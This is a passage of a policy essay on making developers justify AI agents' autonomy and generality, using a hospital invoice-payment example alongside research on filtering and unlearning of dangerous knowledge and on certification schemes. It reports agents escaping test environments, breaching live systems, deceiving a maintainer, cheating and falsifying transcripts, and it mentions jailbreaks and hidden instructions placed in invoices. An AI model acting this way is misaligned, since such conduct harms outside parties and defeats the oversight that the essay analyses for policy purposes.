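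Similar incidents happened elsewhere. The Czech site Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet* describes one at Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. A configuration mistake let OpenAI's agents onto the internet, where they attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one in the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr's *Το AI της Anthropic δημιούργησε ψεύτικες ταυτότητες για να εξαπατήσει ανθρώπους*.

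All of these cases come from security tests, in which people ask agents to break into systems. We can learn little from them about how often an agent that pays invoices would cause harm. They also don't show what the same model would have done if a person had approved each action.

Still, they give a regulator a reason to review autonomy and the model together. Under the same conditions, five models caused no known trouble and one caused a lot. But a review that only asked Mythos 5 questions could easily have missed the danger, which came from letting it act unsupervised for days.

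### Who chooses the autonomy?

The Hugging Face breach partly supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers choose an agent's autonomy. OpenAI trained its research model to persist and to work with other agents, and it decided to run the agents without anyone watching each one. But it didn't choose to let agents on separate tasks talk to each other. It believes this behaviour came from the training for teamwork. A developer can get more autonomy than it chose, so a reviewer needs evidence of what the system does as well as the developer's reasons.

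A bigger problem for the premise is that users can easily add autonomy themselves. Mitchell and colleagues' sample code for a multi-step agent is a short loop that runs the next step for as long as the model's output calls for another. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside programmer published AutoGPT, free software that put GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. A developer can monitor such uses and cut them off if it sells access to its model over the internet, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

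Reed and colleagues would therefore divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented. They object to putting the whole burden on one company, because it would then have to answer for things it did not know about and could not control. The organisation using the AI would keep the main responsibility, but the companies that built and adapted the system would bear some too.

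The premise works better if it applies to whoever removed the last person who could have said no. For Design C, that is probably the software supplier. The company that trained the model would still have to explain why it made the model so persistent, since no customer chose that.

### Why should anyone have to give reasons?

People who risk only their own money or safety don't usually owe anyone an explanation. But an agent's mistakes can also harm people who never agreed to use it, whom Reed and colleagues call recipients. Examples are the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive and a supplier whose payment an agent sends to a fraudster.

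Taken literally, though, the third premise would cover far too much. A carmaker that fits a more powerful engine also chooses a risk for other people, but it doesn't usually have to prove that drivers need the extra power. Requiring a separate justification for autonomy therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that autonomy is risky.

Autonomy needs its own justification when the harm would fall on outsiders and be hard to undo, and a less autonomous design could do the job at a reasonable cost. Design C plausibly meets all three conditions, since a hospital may never recover money it sent to a fraudster, and the less autonomous Design B already exists. An agent that sorts its owner's holiday photos meets hardly any of them. Requiring a justification for both would waste a lot of effort on the photo agent.

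### Is autonomy where the value lies?

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for autonomy in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Some people had hoped to avoid the dangers of agents by building "tool AIs", which would provide information and leave every action to a person.

Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. Agents don't have to wait for a person, so they are faster and cheaper, and companies that use them will beat those that don't. Agents will also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what software to use.

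Both points have held up fairly well. Design C saves the hospital about one full-time job, and METR found that OpenAI's agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, although in this case they were getting better at cheating.

But Branwen's argument mainly explains why developers will want to supply autonomy, and doesn't show that they should be excused from justifying it. If most of a product's value comes from its autonomy, its developer should easily be able to say what that value is. The argument is stronger against a slow or expensive review, since a company stuck in one could lose customers to rivals that aren't.

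Usage data can also show how much autonomy users want. In Anthropic's data on its programming agent, even experienced users kept the power to approve each action in nearly 60% of sessions. Some of their employers may have required this, and programmers aren't typical users. Even so, autonomy can't always have been worth the risk to them.

### Approval by habit

If people approve almost everything without reading it, removing them adds little risk. Designs B and C would then differ mostly in appearance.

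Good evidence for this worry comes from medicine, where software has long warned doctors about possible problems with prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. They were often right, because many alerts didn't matter for the patient. But doctors who are used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may well dismiss an important one too.

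Checking can lose most of its benefit when it becomes a habit. In the 100-step example, suppose the person checks every step but catches only one mistake in ten. The chance that at least one mistake gets through is then about 60%, barely lower than with no checks.

The volume of agent activity makes this worse. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person 194 hours to read at ten seconds each, and these were only part of what the agents did.

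However, people don't always approve things by habit. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code was considering an unusual request from strangers rather than one of thousands of routine invoices. Anthropic's experienced users also interrupted their agents more often than beginners did.

Habitual approval is therefore a reason to ask more of developers. To get credit for the clerk's review, the developer of Design B should have to show that clerks catch forged invoices, for example by adding some fakes to the queue and counting how many the clerks stop.

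### AI that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, thinks much of the value of advanced AI is available without agents. He and his co-authors argue this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would build theories to explain the data it has, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is.

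They suggest that scientists could use it to speed up their research. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

A guardrail of this kind could help with the problem of habit. If it checked the hospital's 10,000 invoices each month and held back the 300 most suspicious, the clerk could review those in five hours, at a minute each, instead of spending 167 hours on all of them.

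In 2025 the Scientist AI was still a research plan. Branwen's second argument applies to it, since a system that can't run its own experiments may learn less than one that can. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers.

OpenAI already uses a cruder guardrail, software that reads what its models write as they reason and alerts staff to signs of trouble. The company claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the software works, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation with this incident in mind. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, which is a problem for any guardrail that relies on those records.

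Even an imperfect guardrail would give a reviewer another design to compare with Design C. The developer would then have to explain why its system needs to pay all 10,000 invoices alone, when it could pay 9,700 and leave the rest to the clerk.

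## Can generality be limited, and what is lost if it is?

The hospital's software supplier could turn Design C back into Design B in an afternoon by restoring the block on payments. Making the general model inside both designs as narrow as Design A's invoice reader would be much harder, because nobody chose most of what that model can do.

Developers train a language model mostly by having it predict missing words in a huge amount of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to specify a task. Predicting the next word of a recipe takes some knowledge of cooking, and predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of code. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the model builds an internal representation of language that it can apply to tasks nobody trained it for.

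A model can gain a capability from a small amount of training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on English documents that contained occasional scraps of French, and it learned basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026) recount this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and conclude that large-scale training gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

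Developers have some control over a model's generality because they choose its training data. But they can't list everything the model is able to do, as they can with an agent's permissions.

### Measuring breadth

The EU's AI Act counts a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", but doesn't specify how many tasks that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk above 100 times that much compute.

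The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality. In one of its examples, a model that uses ten times the threshold isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still count if it is good at many different things. Design A's invoice reader would fall outside the definition, and the model in Designs B and C would almost certainly fall inside it, but the rule doesn't measure how much broader a model's abilities are than its job requires.

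*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that standard. The score covers ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10%. These abilities come from the theory of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

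Adding up a model's marks in each domain lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so one severe weakness pulls the whole score down. In the extreme case, multiplying GPT-5's ten marks rather than adding them would give it zero, because at least one of the marks is zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-part definition with fixing the range of abilities in advance, so nobody can pass a system by testing only what it does well. But the definition does not specify whether an ability counts if a person has to prompt the system to use it.

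These scores would be of limited use to a reviewer, who needs to know what a model can do beyond its job and which of those things are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialist know-how, so a model could probably learn to engineer viruses without raising its score. A list of hazardous subjects, with a test for each, would be more useful.

### Training on narrow data

The most direct way to get a narrow model is to train it only on its task. Design A's supplier could collect 100,000 old invoices, have clerks mark the four fields on each, and train a small network to find those fields. The training data would contain no recipes or computer programs, so the network couldn't learn to write them.

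Training a model only on narrow data doesn't always work. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes experiments on an artificial task in which some skills build on others. Networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, because they needed to learn easier skills first. A model that reads invoices might similarly need a fair grasp of ordinary English before it could understand a dispute in a covering email. A developer who could demonstrate such a need would have a good reason to train broadly.

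### Filtering out dangerous material

Developers can also train a model on a broad range of subjects but leave out a dangerous one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

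A program searched every document for suspicious terms such as "pathogen" and flagged any document containing at least two. The strictest filter then removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small AI model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase. Running that model took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

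The filtered models were tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of four answers, so questions that other models could guess from the answers alone were removed. A harder version of the test didn't show the options together. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version and no worse than an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

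O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by retraining the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas earlier protections had typically failed within several hundred steps. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a government or a rich criminal group could train for much longer.

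Filtering also failed to stop models from answering dangerous questions when someone gave them a passage containing the answer. A second technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text and largely prevented this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Giving a filtered model web access, as in Design C, may therefore undo some of the protection that filtering provides.

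Rathi and Radford filtered more finely, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but was not noticeably worse on other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the compute only about 30-fold.

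Token filtering made it easier to teach the models to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model that knows nothing about a subject to be bad at recognising which questions to refuse. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size, which is encouraging, though both teams worked with models far smaller than frontier ones.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

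A developer can try to make a trained model unlearn a subject. One common method, representation misdirection, retrains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal signals, while other text produces the usual ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared unlearning with filtering, again using medicine as the stand-in. They also tried suppressing the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then retrained each model on medical articles and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion parameters were:

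| Method | Retraining needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filter out medical documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filter out medical documents, then unlearn | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filter out medical tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filter out medical documents and suppress medicine during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Unlearning added very little protection. Suppression made the limit about 20 times harder to undo than filtering alone did, but undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

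These numbers look much worse than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi removed a whole field and checked how soon a model could predict ordinary medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues asked difficult questions about a small set of hazards. A model can probably relearn the style of medical articles well before it relearns much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after much more retraining. A regulator that required limits to "survive retraining" would have to specify the test, or developers could choose one that suited them.

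All four methods also made the models worse at biology, the closest subject to medicine, and unlearning did the most damage. This is a general problem with removing a subject, because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to limit a model's generality by removing its knowledge of a chosen subject. During training, the developer steers what the model learns about the subject into one part of the network, then deletes that part. What the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject mostly ends up there too, so the method can tolerate some mistakes in labelling.

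### Distilling a specialist

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The hospital's supplier could have the general model read 100,000 invoices and train a small model on its answers. The small model would be unlikely to learn much else, because it would see only answers about invoices.

Distillation can also make unlearning harder to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a general model unlearned a skill, and a fresh model then learned to imitate it. The fresh model took much longer to relearn the skill than the original did, and in some cases nearly as long as a model trained on filtered data.

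Making a specialized model by removing parts of a general one is hard. *On the creation of narrow AI* finds that a skill often isn't confined to particular parts of the network, so a developer can't simply delete the rest.

### Restricting the finished product

The easiest way to limit generality is to leave the model's abilities intact and restrict what people can do with them. Developers train models to refuse certain topics, and they run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. Rathi and Radford reviewed the evidence and are pessimistic about both methods. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the restrictions and expose abilities the model still has.

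Limits outside the model can be firmer. The hospital's supplier could pass the model's output through an ordinary program that accepts only a name, an amount, a date and an account number. Users couldn't then get an essay or a computer virus out of the system, however cleverly they worded a request. A fraudster might still get the wrong account number through, so the program narrows what the system can do without making its payments safe. This limit also fails if people can download the model and run it without the program.

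Most of these methods remove one subject and leave the model very general. A model with no knowledge of pathogens can still write contracts, code and poetry. Only narrow training, distillation and tight limits on the product come close to producing a system that does only one task, such as reading invoices.

### Specialised services and tool AI

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many specialised services could provide the benefits of very advanced AI. One service might translate and another might design machines, while others would develop new services as people needed them. The collection would be general, even though no single agent had to do everything. Drexler claims that general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond this. He accepts that services would bring their own risks, since bad actors could use them or build dangerous agents with their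 help.

Drexler's proposal leaves room for general models. He thinks a translation service can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. Design B is roughly this kind of service, since it uses a broad model for one bounded job. His argument is therefore a better reason to question a product's range of tasks than the breadth of its model.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related case for "tool AI", systems that people can reliably control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under stricter rules as the risk rises, but not systems with all three at or above top human level. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says "we may lose surprisingly little" under these limits, because narrow systems already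 beat people at games and some scientific predictions, and experts could use such tools to speed up their work. He concedes that some medical cures would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real loss.

However, general models often beat specialist models at their own subject. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4, with careful prompting but no extra medical training, outscored Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions. This is limited evidence for generality, because Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general model with additional medical training, and answering exam questions is different from treating patients. Still, the result suggests that a small model trained only on medicine would struggle to compete at tasks involving a lot of language.

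Specialized models also cost more to build if a customer wants many things done. A hospital with 50 kinds of paperwork might need 50 narrow models, each with its own training data and upkeep, or one general model with 50 sets of instructions. And limiting generality rules out uses nobody has thought of yet, a loss that can't be estimated in advance.

The loss may be small for the hospital's invoices, because most are routine and the supplier could send the general model only the ones the narrow model can't handle. A company selling a research assistant would lose much more, because its customers don't know in advance what they'll need to ask.

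### Should rules apply to models or uses?

Wang and colleagues think general-purpose AI is a poor target for regulation because rules for it are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model might screen job applicants, which could lead to discrimination; draft legal documents, which could expose a client's secrets; and write children's stories, which could be unsuitable for children. A rule for the model has to ignore the details that make each use risky, which leaves regulators with little to measure except size and compute.

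Some would instead attach rules to a model's uses and their effects, much as medical regulators review a device for its intended use. This would also make testing easier, because a reviewer can check an invoice reader against invoices with known answers, but no equivalent test exists for a model that could be doing almost anything.

Their argument suits the necessity test well, because nobody can sensibly say whether a model needs to be general without considering a specific task. A reviewer can ask, for example, whether reading invoices requires generality.

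But some risks aren't tied to a particular use. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't declare that purpose to a regulator. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so a rule about commercial uses would not have covered it. The Commission's guidelines treat systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them.

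Wang and colleagues would deal with misuse by looking at the whole chain of events that leads to harm, including the parts that don't involve AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers are buying. That would help against biological weapons but not against hacking, because hackers don't need to order anything from a laboratory.

A justification requirement could cover both levels. The hospital's supplier would explain why it used a general model for invoices, and the company that trained the model would explain why it left hazardous subjects in the training data. It is reasonable to ask this of the company now that O'Brien and colleagues have filtered out one such subject with little extra computation, at least in a small model. If the company answered that vaccine researchers need the virology, it would have to explain why everyone else gets it too.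 O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could keep such material in a separate database and let the model draw on it only for trusted users.

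## How would a justification requirement work?

A regulator must first decide which systems need a justification, what the developer must submit, and when. Three published designs differ on all three points. Aguirre counts how many risky properties a system has. Feng and colleagues would certify how far an agent acts without its user. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report, covers a frontier model from before its training until after its release.

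None of the three includes a necessity test. They deal almost entirely with safety, but each leaves room for a regulator to ask why a feature is there.

### Tiers that count properties

Aguirre sorts AI by three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can do tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make the system do so. Driverless cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
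- Generality is strong if the system handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but driverless cars don't.
- Intelligence, meaning capability, is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies, and so does OpenAI's o3, but GPT-4 doesn't.

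The developer's duties grow with the number of strong properties:

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case and independent audits that satisfy national authorities |
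| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the authority's approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus required features such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Ban, until countries agree to lift the cap | The same ban |

When Aguirre published the scheme in March 2025, nobody had trained a model using 10²⁷ operations. Running a model at 10²⁰ operations a second would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were then in common use.

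The training count includes the computation behind any AI-generated training data. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the small model's count includes the large one's training. This stops developers from getting under the cap by distilling, but it also means that if the hospital's tiny invoice reader learned from a frontier model, it would have a frontier model's count, even though it can only read invoices.

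RT-3 allows a developer to deploy a system that is strong in all three properties if the developer can guarantee that the risk stays below an authorised level. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. *Certified Safe* found in 2024 that no reliable method existed for estimating the probability of most risks from frontier models. If that is still true, RT-3 is close to a ban on such systems in practice, which is probably what Aguirre wants.

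Counting properties is simple, but it treats all three as equally dangerous in every system. Aguirre concedes that a narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of viruses should probably go in a higher tier than counting would put it in.

### Liability until the rules are ready

The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entering into force. Aguirre doubts there is time for such a long process and would start by changing who pays for harm, which needs less detailed rules.

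Companies that build or run systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a judge could order a dangerous project to stop.

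A developer could return to ordinary liability, which in the US usually depends on fault, by showing that its system fits one of five safe harbours:

- It is small, with computation at least ten times below the caps.
- It is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below human experts at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that the developer designed and trained it for.
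- It is passive, so that even after modest changes it could do very little without direct human control.
- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

To use the first of these, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the computation. For the others, it needs a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor has approved.

Suppose Design C, built on a frontier model, sends $5,000 to a fraudster. Whoever bore the loss could claim all of it from the company that trained the model or from the hospital's software supplier, without proving that either was careless. Reed and colleagues object to this arrangement because a company may have to pay for something it couldn't control. Its advantage is that the victim doesn't have to work out which part of the system failed.

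The safe harbour for weak systems suits ordinary harms poorly. If Design C used a model that was worse than a clerk at reading invoices, the system would qualify as weak and escape strict liability, even though it would probably misdirect more money. Aguirre is mainly worried about catastrophes, which a weak model is less likely to cause.

Under the scheme, a developer can combine autonomy, generality and intelligence without explaining why it needs all three, provided it accepts the duties and the liability. If those are too burdensome, it can drop one of the three. A regulator then doesn't need to judge whether the hospital needs an agent that can make payments on its own. But a rich company might accept the duties and liability for a feature that adds little, and the people it puts at risk would never hear why.

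### Certifying a level of autonomy

An autonomy certificate applies to an agent as its developer has set it up. To get one, the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This works like a safety case, but it argues that the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. Feng and colleagues suggest the third party could be a government body such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

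The third party then runs its own private tests. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate for that level, which other developers and even other agents can read. If they don't, the developer can change the agent or the case and try again.

For Design B, the software supplier would claim Level 4, where the user is an approver. Its autonomy case might describe the block on payments and include logs from 1,000 test invoices, none of which the agent paid without a clerk's approval. The third party might then try to get a payment through without that approval, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice.

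A certificate of this kind doesn't show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues give the example of a safety test for whether an agent can earn money on its own. A Level 5 agent might pass the test, while a Level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask permission. If a user only has to click "yes" for the Level 4 agent to continue, the two agents are about equally risky. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, which would also cover what happens after the user approves.

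They also sketch a test for finding an agent's level, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it fails, it tries again while a person approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4, and the person helps more in each round until the agent passes. Identifying a Level 1 agent this way takes five rounds, so testers can instead start at the level they expect.

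However, this measures how much help an agent needs, which isn't the same as how much freedom its developer gave it. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and Design C pays 90% of test invoices correctly when it works alone and 98% when someone approves each payment. The test would put it at Level 4, even though it never asks for approval. Knowing that Design C needs a clerk would be very useful to the hospital. But to check that an agent goes "no higher" than its stated level, a tester should put it in situations where it ought to stop and see whether it does.

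A regulator could turn an autonomy case into a fuller justification by also requiring the developer to explain why the next lower level of autonomy wouldn't be enough. The supplier of Design C would have to explain what the hospital loses if a clerk approves each payment, and the supplier of Design B would have to explain why the agent shouldn't consult the clerk earlier.

### The hospital's designs under both schemes

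The two schemes give quite different results if Designs B and C use a current frontier model:

| Design | Tier under Aguirre | Certificate under Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A: narrow model reads, clerk pays | RT-0 or RT-1 | Level 1, if it needs one at all |
| B: general model drafts, clerk approves | Probably RT-3 | Level 4 |
| C: general model pays alone | RT-3 | Level 5, or Level 4 if it brings unresolved cases to a clerk |

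Design A is narrow and takes no actions. But if it reads invoices as well as an experienced clerk, it matches human experts at its best task and moves up to RT-1. This makes little difference, since developers in RT-1 have no duties before training and may have none before deployment.

The main disagreement is over Design B. The clerk approves every payment, so Feng and colleagues would certify it at a lower level than Design C, which is fully unsupervised. But Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and the supplier could lift the block on payments in an afternoon. The model is also general and, if it's a current frontier model, probably intelligent enough to count as strong. Design B would then be in the same tier as Design C, despite the clerk's approvals.

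The disagreement is about how far a regulator can trust the block to stay in place. The certificate becomes invalid if the supplier lifts the block, but this protects people only if somebody notices. Aguirre's rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it removes much of the supplier's reason to keep the clerk.

It would be reasonable to use Aguirre's rule for the model and the certificate for the system around it. The company that trained the model can't promise that every customer will keep a person involved, so it should assume that some won't. The hospital's supplier can make that promise about its own product, and could make it more credible by giving someone else control of the block. If the hospital's bank refused any payment without a code from the clerk, the supplier couldn't turn Design B into Design C by itself, and Design B would no longer be easy to make autonomous.

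A Level 4 certificate could cover both Design B and a version of Design C that consults a clerk only about unresolved invoices, because users at Level 4 can choose which actions need their approval. To distinguish the two, the certificate would have to list the actions that always need a person's approval, starting with payments.

### How many models would be in the top tiers?

Almost every frontier model that companies now offer for use in agents would probably be in RT-3. Aguirre already counted GPT-4 as general and o3 as intelligent, and today's frontier models are more capable than either. AISI ran seven models unsupervised with internet access in its July 2026 exercise, so all seven were evidently easy to make autonomous. The intelligence of the weaker ones is more doubtful, because whether a model has "expert-level" performance across "a broad range of tasks" is largely a matter of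 judgement.

It's harder to say how many would be in RT-4, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. *Certified Safe* reports that training computation had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If the largest model of March 2025 used only a tenth of Aguirre's cap, fourfold annual growth would have taken its successors past the cap in about 20 months, in November 2026. Growth may have slowed since, but it's quite plausible that some current models would be illegal under the scheme as written.

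The tiers, which would have separated the models of early 2025 fairly well, would now put most frontier models in one group. That may be right if these models are dangerous enough to belong there. But an authority would have to approve safety plans for all of them before training, and it couldn't use the tier to decide which to examine first.

The caps also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, a developer could match a model at the cap with a tenth of the computation after two and a half years. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Both proposals would let the authorities adjust the figure, which they would have to do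 repeatedly.

### Approval from training onwards

*Certified Safe* borrows most of its process from the certification of new aircraft designs. It imagines a new federal agency, though an existing one could do the same job, and a board of officials and independent experts for each large project. The process has five steps:

1. Planning. The developer tells the regulator how much computation it intends to use. Projects below 10²⁶ operations usually leave the process here. The report came out in August 2024, when no model had reached that level, but California and New York have since put the same number in their laws.
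2. Training authorisation. The developer describes the model, its data and where it plans to deploy it. It also supplies a training timeline, predictions of the model's abilities, safety measures and proof that its data centres are secure. It can't start training until the regulator agrees.
3. Training. The regulator monitors the work. Meanwhile the two sides write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and a plan for testing each one. Doing this during the months of training saves time later.
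4. Testing. The developer runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones.
5. Deployment. The regulator issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The developer also gets instructions for keeping the model safe, which include regular tests, incident reports and inspections.

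The list of requirements matters most, and the report says that writing it is one of the hardest parts. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, and together they should cover everything that could make the model unfit for release. Even a long list of precise tests can miss the thing that goes wrong, so the regulator can add special conditions for unusual features. For example, if a model is found during training to be able to use the web on its own, the regulator might require it to obey the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors may not access.

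If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change either the model or the planned deployment. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so the report predicts that developers will prefer to limit where they deploy it. For example, a developer might give up web access to avoid a requirement about web attacks. This is the closest the process comes to a necessity test, because the developer has to decide whether the feature is worth the extra work. But the developer only has to decide this after a failure, so a feature that passes its tests stays in even if nobody needs it.

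A regulator could ask much earlier whether the product needs a feature. In the planning step, the developer and the regulator already discuss which features they expect to be able to show are safe, and they could also discuss which ones the product requires. Dropping a feature would also be easiest at that point.

The main limitation for the hospital is that *Certified Safe* covers models but not the systems other companies build from them. Designs B and C share a model, so both would rely on the same approval. The deployment card can require human oversight, and a card that banned payments without a person's approval would rule out Design C. But the card goes to the company that trained the model, and that company would have to pass the condition on to the hospital's supplier and check that the supplier followed it.

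### What happens before release

Release is too late to review a model's generality, which is hard to remove after training. If a regulator waits until then to ask why a model contains so much knowledge of virology, the developer can truthfully reply that removing it properly would mean training the model again. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it before release. Developers should therefore justify generality before training, but they can wait to justify autonomy until someone proposes to let the model act.

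That may still be well before release. A release gate would never have applied to the research model in the Hugging Face breach, for example, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

Some proposals deliberately exempt agents that are not yet in live use. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes software that would block any agent without a valid certificate in live use, but not during development or rehearsal. This exemption makes sense for a bank testing an agent on made-up customers, but less sense for a frontier developer whose test agents may find a way onto the internet.

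Approval before training is difficult because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A developer might not know whether it's about to train an RT-2 or an RT-3 model. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would predict a range for the model's test scores at several points during training. If a score fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps add security. The regulator could pause training in an extreme case, such as a model that equals the best in the world only a third of the way through training.

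This gives developers a reason to predict honestly. If they guess too high, they take precautions they don't need, and if they guess too low, they risk a pause. However, under the report's proposal, developers could give wide ranges for especially novel models, which are the ones most likely to surprise everyone.

Internal deployment is harder to police. *Certified Safe* treats it as a kind of deployment that needs approval, but with some lighter requirements. For example, a model that only trusted employees use might need fewer tests for bias. But once a supervised training run ends, a company could secretly copy the model and have its engineers use it. Unlike a huge training run, a copy on the company's own computers would be easy to hide, and *Certified Safe* rates this among the most serious obstacles to its plan.

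A regulator's best defense against deception by companies is to protect and reward employees who speak up. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. In August 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the devices, and the company admitted using them soon afterwards. But a regulator can't count on an employee coming forward, and by the time this one did, millions of the cars were already on the road.

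Standing conditions would work better than approval for every internal test, which would hold up the results a reviewer needs to judge the model. A developer could run tests freely in a sealed environment, but would have to record a reason before giving agents internet access or leaving them unwatched for days. AISI's staff now have to justify internet access in their own exercises, so a rule like this is at least workable for a team that tests frontier models.

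### What happens after a change

After release, developers often fine-tune a model (train it a little more on new data), add tools, or rewrite its instructions. Each change can weaken the argument for approving the product.

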